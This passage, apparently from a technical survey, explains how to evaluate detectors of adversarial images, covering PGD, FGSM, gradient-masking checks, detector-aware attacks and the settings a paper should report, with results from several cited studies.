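AutoAttack also lowered the accuracy of the two networks from 2017, from published figures of 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. On MNIST, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 88.56%, further than either form of Auto-PGD, so an attack that doesn't use gradients can sometimes be stronger than those that do. If more than one component fools the classifier, a paper that reports detection on "AutoAttack" should say which component's image the detector received, because an image changed just enough to cause an error is very different from one changed by the whole budget.

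### Gradient masking and how to check for it

A classifier masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three common causes. The defence may contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network. Or its computation may be so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

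One of these defences converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros that record whether the value is above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on. With additional training against attacks, the network kept 80% accuracy under a multi-step attack designed for this defence, but only 67% on images made to fool a different network. When Athalye and colleagues computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the conversion, accuracy fell to 30%.

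If FGSM fools a classifier more often than PGD does, the tester should first suspect a problem with the PGD run. PGD can reach any image that FGSM can, and it uses more gradients, so it should do at least as much damage. If it does less, it has probably become stuck, perhaps because of masked gradients or bad settings. In the two-value example with steps of 2ε, PGD ends at a loss of −6 after any even number of steps, while FGSM ends at 0. Total success rates can hide a smaller problem of this kind, so the tester should also count the images on which FGSM fools the classifier and PGD does not.

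When PGD succeeds much more often than FGSM, this can be a sign of catastrophic overfitting, so FGSM alone is not a reliable test for networks trained on one-step attacks. *Make Some Noise*, which studies such training, therefore measures accuracy with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checks a robustly trained classifier for all five, using 20-step PGD as the main attack.

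| Warning sign | Accuracy found |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | 76.31% after one step, 43.65% after 20 |
| Attacking through another network works better than attacking directly | 59.17% through another network, 43.65% directly |
| An unlimited budget does not fool the classifier every time | 0% at ε = 255/255 |
| Random changes succeed where PGD fails | No errors among 100 random points per image |
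| A larger ε does not help the attack | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64 levels |

None of the signs appears, but the random search for errors tried fewer points than the 100,000 or more that Athalye and colleagues suggest. If the single PGD step was smaller than ε, the one-step result is also a weaker check than FGSM would be.

Passing all five checks does not prove that the attack is good. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that showed no clear sign of gradient masking but still looked more robust than they were. The gradients were usable, but one part of the loss dominated the others and pushed the attack in a poor direction.

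Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check, which plants an adversarial example and tests whether the attack finds it. For each clean image, they draw random points well inside the budget and others on its edge. They then replace only the classifier's last layer with a new two-class layer trained to separate the inner points from the edge points perfectly. The clean image belongs with the inner points, so every edge point is a known adversarial example within the budget.

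The tester then runs the original attack on the modified classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try random search with about as many attempts as the attack has steps, because a test that random search passes is too easy to be informative. Of 13 published defences, 11 had been evaluated with attacks that failed this test.

In one case, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let the network's batch-normalisation statistics (running averages used to rescale the activations) change during the attack. Freezing them and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the attack's success rate to 100%. The same corrections lowered the defence's accuracy under attack on the real task from 60.15% to about 1%.

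The check can miss errors in how a tester uses an attack. One flawed evaluation passed the check even though it raised the loss for the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one. When the classifier misclassified a clean image, the attack could push it towards the right answer. The planted problem contains no such images, because its classifier labels every clean image correctly.

Detector tests need these checks even when the attacker ignores the detector. If the attack gets stuck, the detector is tested on images that a competent attacker would not use. For attacks that take the detector into account, Zimmermann and colleagues plant an image that the detector accepts and, in a separate test, one that it flags.

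### Stopping at the first error or running on

An attack can stop as soon as the classifier is wrong or continue for all its steps. The success rate may be the same either way, but the images differ. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and on a clean image the logit of the correct class is 4 higher than the other, which gives the correct class a probability of 98%. BIM takes ten steps of ε/10, each of which shifts this difference by 2 towards the wrong class. The classifier is first wrong at the third step.

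| | Stop at the first error | Run all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the wrong class | 2 | 16 |
| Confidence in the wrong answer | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| Change to each pixel value | 0.3ε | ε |
| AUROC of the ideal pixel-noise detector | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Flagged if confidence is below 95% | yes | no |

The pixel-noise detector from the earlier thought experiment, with the same invented spread of clean readings, nearly misses the attack that stops early but catches the one that keeps running. A detector that flags low confidence does the opposite. Which attack is harder to detect depends on the detector, so a tester who uses only one may miss the case where the detector fails.

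Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, for this choice. At κ = 0, the wrong class only has to be barely ahead, which gives a low-confidence adversarial example. A higher κ requires the wrong class to lead by that many logit units. Athalye and colleagues computed high-confidence examples against the original classifier, without using any knowledge of the LID detector, and the detector still failed to detect them.

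### More steps and the detector's score

More steps give PGD more chances to raise the loss, but a stronger attack on the classifier can leave the detector's score unchanged. Bhusal and colleagues reran their PGD test at 8/255 with 100 steps instead of 40, comparing five detectors on six dataset-classifier pairs. The AUROC changed by 0.03 or less in 26 of the 30 cases.

That stability is plausible because 40 steps of ε/10 are enough to move a value across the full allowed range, from −ε to +ε, twice. If the loss has levelled off, further steps will change the image without making the attack much stronger.

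The main exception was the VGG classifier on CIFAR-10.

| Detector, CIFAR-10 VGG | AUROC, 40 steps | AUROC, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| MagNet | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| U-LOO | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| TWS | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| PASA | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that no method degraded significantly, but the drops for feature squeezing and TWS are large. As suggested earlier for feature squeezing's low scores on PGD, this may be because the more confident the classifier is in its wrong answer, the less that answer changes when the detector alters the image.

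More steps can also make an attack easier to detect. On the ImageNet ResNet, PASA's AUROC was 0.37 on BIM with 10 steps and 0.97 on PGD with 40, while TWS's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.57. PGD also had a random start, so these results do not isolate the effect of the number of steps.

### A stronger attack without knowledge of the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors, first with an attacker who did not know a detector was present. One detector was a small network that Metzen and colleagues had attached to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It detected 99% of the images made by two simple attacks, FGSM and one that makes large changes to a few pixels. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the best version they could train detected 81% while flagging 28% of clean images.

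Under the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, that pair of rates corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector would catch about 43% of the attacked images. Carlini and Wagner do not give the false positive rate behind the 99%, so the actual drop is hard to measure.

The attacks also differ in more than strength, because Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong class. On the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, its changes had an average L2 size of 0.169. If the pixel values span a range of 1, an FGSM change at 1/255 is larger, with an L2 size of 0.22. The detector may have done worse because the changes were tiny, because the attack optimised them better, or both. Running FGSM and PGD at the same ε, and then the L2 attack at a matched L2 size, would help separate these explanations.

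Not all the other detectors in the study did badly on the stronger attack. One randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the answer varies. It detected 96% of images from the simple attacks on MNIST. It detected 75% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Another measures how typical the last hidden layer's activations are of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 it scored the attacked image as more typical than the original 80% of the time, so it would have done better with its rule reversed. Carlini and Wagner found six of the ten detectors significantly less effective than believed, even against an attacker who took no steps to evade them.

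### Settings to report

A score on FGSM or PGD needs the following details before another team can reproduce or interpret it.

- The starting point, either the clean image or a random one, and the range of the random start.
- The number of steps *N* and the step size α as a share of ε. For a random start, *N*α should be at least 2ε, and preferably well above it.
- The number of restarts, and the rule for choosing among their results.
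- The loss function, any target class, and whether the attack uses the true label or the predicted one.
- The stopping rule, and whether the detector receives the first image that fools the classifier, the last image or the one with the highest loss. Results for both the first and the last image are better than either alone.
- For AutoAttack, the component that produced each image.
- Whether the classifier's batch-normalisation statistics were frozen during the attack.
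- The classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers and the average L2 size of the changes.
- The attack success rates for FGSM and PGD, with the number of images that only FGSM fooled.
- The loss, the attack success rate and the detector's score at *N* steps and again at 2*N*. If any of them still changes noticeably, the tester should keep doubling the number of steps.
- The results of the masking checks, and the attack's score on planted adversarial examples beside that of random search.

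## Attacks that take the detector into account

Whatever the budget and settings, standard FGSM and PGD are designed only to raise the classifier's loss and do not take the detector's score into account. In the earlier example, clean cats cluster at 0 and clean trucks at 10. PGD might push a cat to 16, because its objective does not favor stopping at 10. A detector that flags the image at 16 has caught an attack that was not designed to evade it. The same budget may still allow an image at 10, which fools the classifier and looks like an ordinary truck to the detector.

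### The combined objective

A detector-aware attack looks for such images by including the anomaly score *s* in the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) \;-\; \lambda\, s(x+\delta).$$

The weight λ sets how much a low score matters compared with a high loss. Setting λ = 0 gives the standard attack. With a very large λ, the best choice is to leave the picture almost unchanged, which keeps the score low but does not fool the classifier. A tester therefore has to try a range of weights and judge the detector on the images that do fool the classifier.

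The best detector-aware attack gets past the detector at least as often as the standard one, because the attacker can always choose λ = 0. A larger budget can't make this attack less successful, since it still allows every smaller change. Standard attacks can succeed undetected less often as the budget grows, as the AutoAttack sweep showed.

Results in *A Few Large Shifts* fit this reasoning. At a 5% false positive rate, its classifier and detector together withstood 75.40% of detector-aware attacks at a budget of 0.01, but only 33.70% at 8/255. None of the five other detectors in that test did better at the larger budget.

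### Why a single step fits it badly

Detector-aware FGSM computes one gradient of the combined objective at the clean image and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. If raising a value would increase both the loss and the anomaly score, the two terms conflict, and the term with the larger gradient determines the direction of the full step for that value. When the classifier is very confident, its loss gradient can be almost zero. The detector term then sets nearly every sign, and the resulting image may look normal to the detector without fooling the classifier.

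The balance between the terms also changes along the way. Many anomaly scores are close to their lowest value at a clean image, so their gradient there gives little warning of how fast they will rise. Take two pixel values with changes *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1 in units of ε, and suppose that

$$L = 2a + b, \qquad s = (a+b)^2, \qquad \lambda = 1 .$$

The classifier is wrong when *L* is above 1, and the detector flags the image when *s* is above 1. The score's gradient is zero at the clean image, so detector-aware FGSM takes the same step as ordinary FGSM, to (1, 1). The loss there is 3 and the score is 4, so the classifier is wrong but the detector flags the image. Ordinary PGD ends at the same point because the loss is linear. Taking several steps of 0.5 on the combined objective leads to a different point.

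| Point (*a*, *b*) | Loss | Score | Gradient of *L* − *s* | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) | raise both |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | (0, −1) | lower *b* |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | raise *a* |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | (0, −1) | lower *b* |
| (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | *a* is at its limit; stay |

The last point fools the classifier and passes the detector. A single smaller step would also have worked, since (0.4, 0.4) has a loss of 1.2 and a score of 0.64. Testing only with detector-aware FGSM at the full budget would make this detector look safe.

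Measurements on a real detector, the one in *A Few Large Shifts*, show the same change. One part of the detector uses small networks to rebuild the activations of earlier layers from those of a late layer and measures the error. The other part measures how much the classifier's answer changes when the image changes slightly. The researchers compared the direction that raises the classifier's loss with the direction that lowers the rebuilding error, using 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 successful PGD images.

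The median cosine between the two directions was −0.03 on clean images, so they were almost unrelated. On PGD images it was −0.76, and the directions conflicted on 99.8% of them. An attacker who computes only the gradient at the clean image would not anticipate this conflict. The second part of the detector showed no consistent conflict, with a median cosine of 0.09 on PGD images.

### A detector near chance at 1/255

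In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen and colleagues tested their detector, a small extra network, against an attack that took it into account. They added the detector's loss to BIM, with a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. They tried eleven weightings of the two losses, from ignoring the detector to ignoring the classifier, and counted only the attacked images that fooled the classifier.

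At two intermediate weights, the detector's accuracy fell close to 50%, while the classifier's accuracy was still below 30%. The detector's accuracy had stayed above 80% against detector-unaware attacks that lowered the classifier's accuracy by as much.

They then trained a new detector against attacks of this kind. For each batch of training images, they generated new attacks on about half of the images, using the current detector and a randomly chosen weight. Training was stable, although the detector and the attack could have kept adapting to each other without settling. The new detector's accuracy stayed above 70% at every weight.

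An accuracy of 70% is far better than chance but offers weak protection. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77 and a detection rate of about 28% at a 5% false positive rate. Metzen and colleagues also tested the new detector on the same kind of attack they trained it on.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that retraining may help by leaving fewer images that fool both networks, or by scattering those images so irregularly that they are hard to find using gradients. The second effect would be a form of gradient masking, and an attack that doesn't use gradients might still succeed.

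### Tests that always include the detector

Some recent papers report only scores against detector-aware attacks. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) studied what happens to a detector when its owner replaces the classifier. Their detector takes activations from four stages of a network and learns how those stages relate. They trained it on one classifier with standard ten-step PGD, adapted it to another, and compared it with a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier.

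All four test attacks used a budget of 8/255 and weighted the classifier and detector terms equally. Each AUROC below is an average over three datasets, three pairs of classifiers and five amounts of training data.

| Detector-aware attack | Steps | Adapted detector | Detector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 | 0.810 |
| Attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 40 | 0.885 | 0.835 |
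| Attack similar to Auto-PGD | 100 | 0.912 | 0.877 |

The adapted detector did worst on FGSM and best on the attack with the most steps, although a single step is poorly suited to the combined objective. The fixed weight may explain this, because a long run can keep increasing the combined objective by raising the classifier's loss, even if the anomaly score rises too. The extra steps would then increase the objective further but make the attack easier to detect. The adapted detector had also trained on PGD images and never on FGSM images. The detector trained from scratch did worst on PGD, so FGSM is not consistently the harder attack to detect.

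Vashagh and Razavi-Far confirm that the attacks worked on the classifier, whose accuracy averaged 9% under attacks aimed at the adapted detector. They give no scores for attacks that ignore the detector, so their results don't show how much adding the detector term weakened the attacks on the classifier. They also tested only one weight for that term. Metzen and colleagues' detector fell close to chance at only two of eleven weights, so a test at a single weight could easily have missed the failure.

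*Learning to Verify*, by the same researchers, reports a much larger effect. The detector is a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the first. The anomaly score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the first classifier's answer. The researchers trained the verifier on attacks that target both networks. These attacks also use recorded activation patterns to make the image's internal activations resemble those of the wrong class.

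Under detector-aware PGD at 8/255, the verifier's AUROC was 0.791 on CIFAR-10, 0.808 on house numbers and 0.799 on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 39% to 47% of the successful attacks. Two other attacks with the same budget, not used in training, gave nearly identical results.

Training against detector-aware attacks accounted for almost all of this. In a run on CIFAR-10 without it, the AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010, and 99.8% of successful attacks evaded the detector. Four standard detectors (maximum probability, energy, a simplified Mahalanobis distance and a logistic regression on activations) did about as badly when the attack targeted their own scores, with CIFAR-10 AUROCs from 0.006 to 0.030.

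These scores are so far below chance that reversing the rule would catch the attacked images, but an attacker who knew about the reversal could aim for an ordinary score instead. By contrast, the plain Mahalanobis detector that Lorenz and colleagues tested did well on standard PGD images from CIFAR-10.

The verifier's protection did not carry over to every kind of change. Against a detector-aware attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, it caught 2.7% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on house numbers, but 62% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. On a 32 × 32 image, 3.0 is 1.7 times the largest L2 change that a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows. If the STL-10 images were kept at their original 96 × 96 pixels, the same limit would allow an L2 change of up to 5.2, so the L2 attack would have had a smaller budget than the attacks used in training.

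### The same detector under both kinds of attack

Papers that run both tests show how much a detector's performance drops when the attack takes it into account. Zhou and colleagues tested their detector, USAD, on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 4/255 with ordinary PGD and with a version that also minimised the detector's statistic. The table gives the share of attacked batches that USAD and each of its two measurements flagged at a 5% false positive rate.

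| Measurement | Images in batch | Ordinary PGD | Detector-aware PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of activations | 10 | 100% | 18.6% |
| Spread of activations | 50 | 100% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 10 | 48.6% | 38.8% |
| Response to noise | 50 | 100% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 10 | 100% | 81.8% |
| Both combined | 50 | 100% | 100% |

With batches of ten images, the spread of the activations appeared twice as good as the response to noise at detecting ordinary PGD, but only half as good once the attack took the detector into account. Zhou and colleagues explain that an attacker can bring the spread back to normal fairly easily, while reducing the response to noise tends to weaken the attack. Larger batches restored much of the lost performance, but a detector that judges one image at a time can't use them.

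The drop was larger for the single-image detector in *A Few Large Shifts*. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with a 5% false positive rate, the classifier and detector together withstood 90.80% of standard FGSM attacks and 99.27% of standard PGD attacks. Under detector-aware PGD with the same number of steps, they withstood between 20.7% and 23.4%. Even with a threshold that flagged half of clean images, at least a quarter of the detector-aware attacks succeeded undetected.

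The researchers tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the largest did the most damage at every threshold. A larger weight might do more damage, so these figures probably overstate the detector's resistance. They also ran a gradient-free attack to check for masked gradients, but it queried only the classifier, so it could not show whether the detector masks its own gradient.

Pairing the detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks helped a great deal. In one test, the pair withstood about 93% of detector-aware attacks at the same false positive rate. In another, pairs using three such classifiers of varying strength withstood 75% to 83%. Because the classifier is harder to fool, the attack has less room to evade the detector as well.

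*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on models that link images and text. Its scores include LID and the average distance from an image's activations to the ten nearest clean examples. The attack took ten steps at 8/255 and altered only the image. The attacker knew the score but used a different set of clean examples from the defender's. The table gives AUROCs on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

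| Model | Nearest neighbours: standard | Detector-aware | LID: standard | Detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' description of the detector as robust in this setting is fair for LID on COCO, a second photograph set, where LID's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.93. The description doesn't fit the nearest-neighbour score, which fell to chance for two of the models on Flickr30k.

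One of their results also shows how a detector-aware test can go wrong. When the attack targeted ALBEF's joint representation of picture and text, including the detector in the attack raised LID's AUROC on Flickr30k from 0.74 to 0.90. A well-tuned detector-aware attack can't be easier to detect than the standard one, because setting the weight on evading the detector to zero gives the standard attack. The weight was probably poorly chosen, although the detector-aware test also used fewer clean examples for this model.

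### Whether standard attacks are worth running

Some researchers hold that only detector-aware results can support a security claim, mainly because an attacker can respond to the defender's chosen detector. *Learning to Verify* argues that a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly, verify the perturbation limits and report attack success, so that a detector does not seem strong only because the attack was weak. The results above support this view. Detectors with near-perfect scores on standard PGD failed against most detector-aware attacks, and standard PGD ranked Zhou and colleagues' two measurements in the wrong order for an attacker who adapts to the detector.

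Others see uses for standard attacks. Metzen and colleagues point out that full access to the detector is a stronger assumption than full access to the classifier. A system often has to show users the classifier's predictions but can keep the detector's output private. Someone who downloads a public classifier and runs PGD on it may know nothing about a private detector a company has added. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as a monitoring layer that triggers other defences or human inspection, and such a layer is useful if it catches attackers who make no effort to evade it.

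Standard attacks also make comparison easier. Researchers can test every detector for a given classifier on the same images, whereas they have to build a detector-aware attack separately for each detector, and a detector may then score well because its attack was badly tuned. Standard attacks are also useful for screening because they take little compute. A detector that misses most successful PGD images at its working threshold will do no better against an attacker who also knows about the detector. A high score is only a reason to test the detector further.

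The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the detector can stay secret. In *A Few Large Shifts*, keeping half the design secret gave little protection. With the threshold set to flag half of all clean images, the system withstood 99.95% of standard PGD attacks, 72% or 73% of attacks on just one of the detector's two parts, and 68.5% of attacks on the full detector score.

A detector is also harder to keep secret if the system visibly rejects the inputs it flags, because even an attacker who can't see the detector can submit many variants and learn which ones pass. Standard attacks are a more realistic test of a system that silently flags inputs for later review, because it reveals much less.
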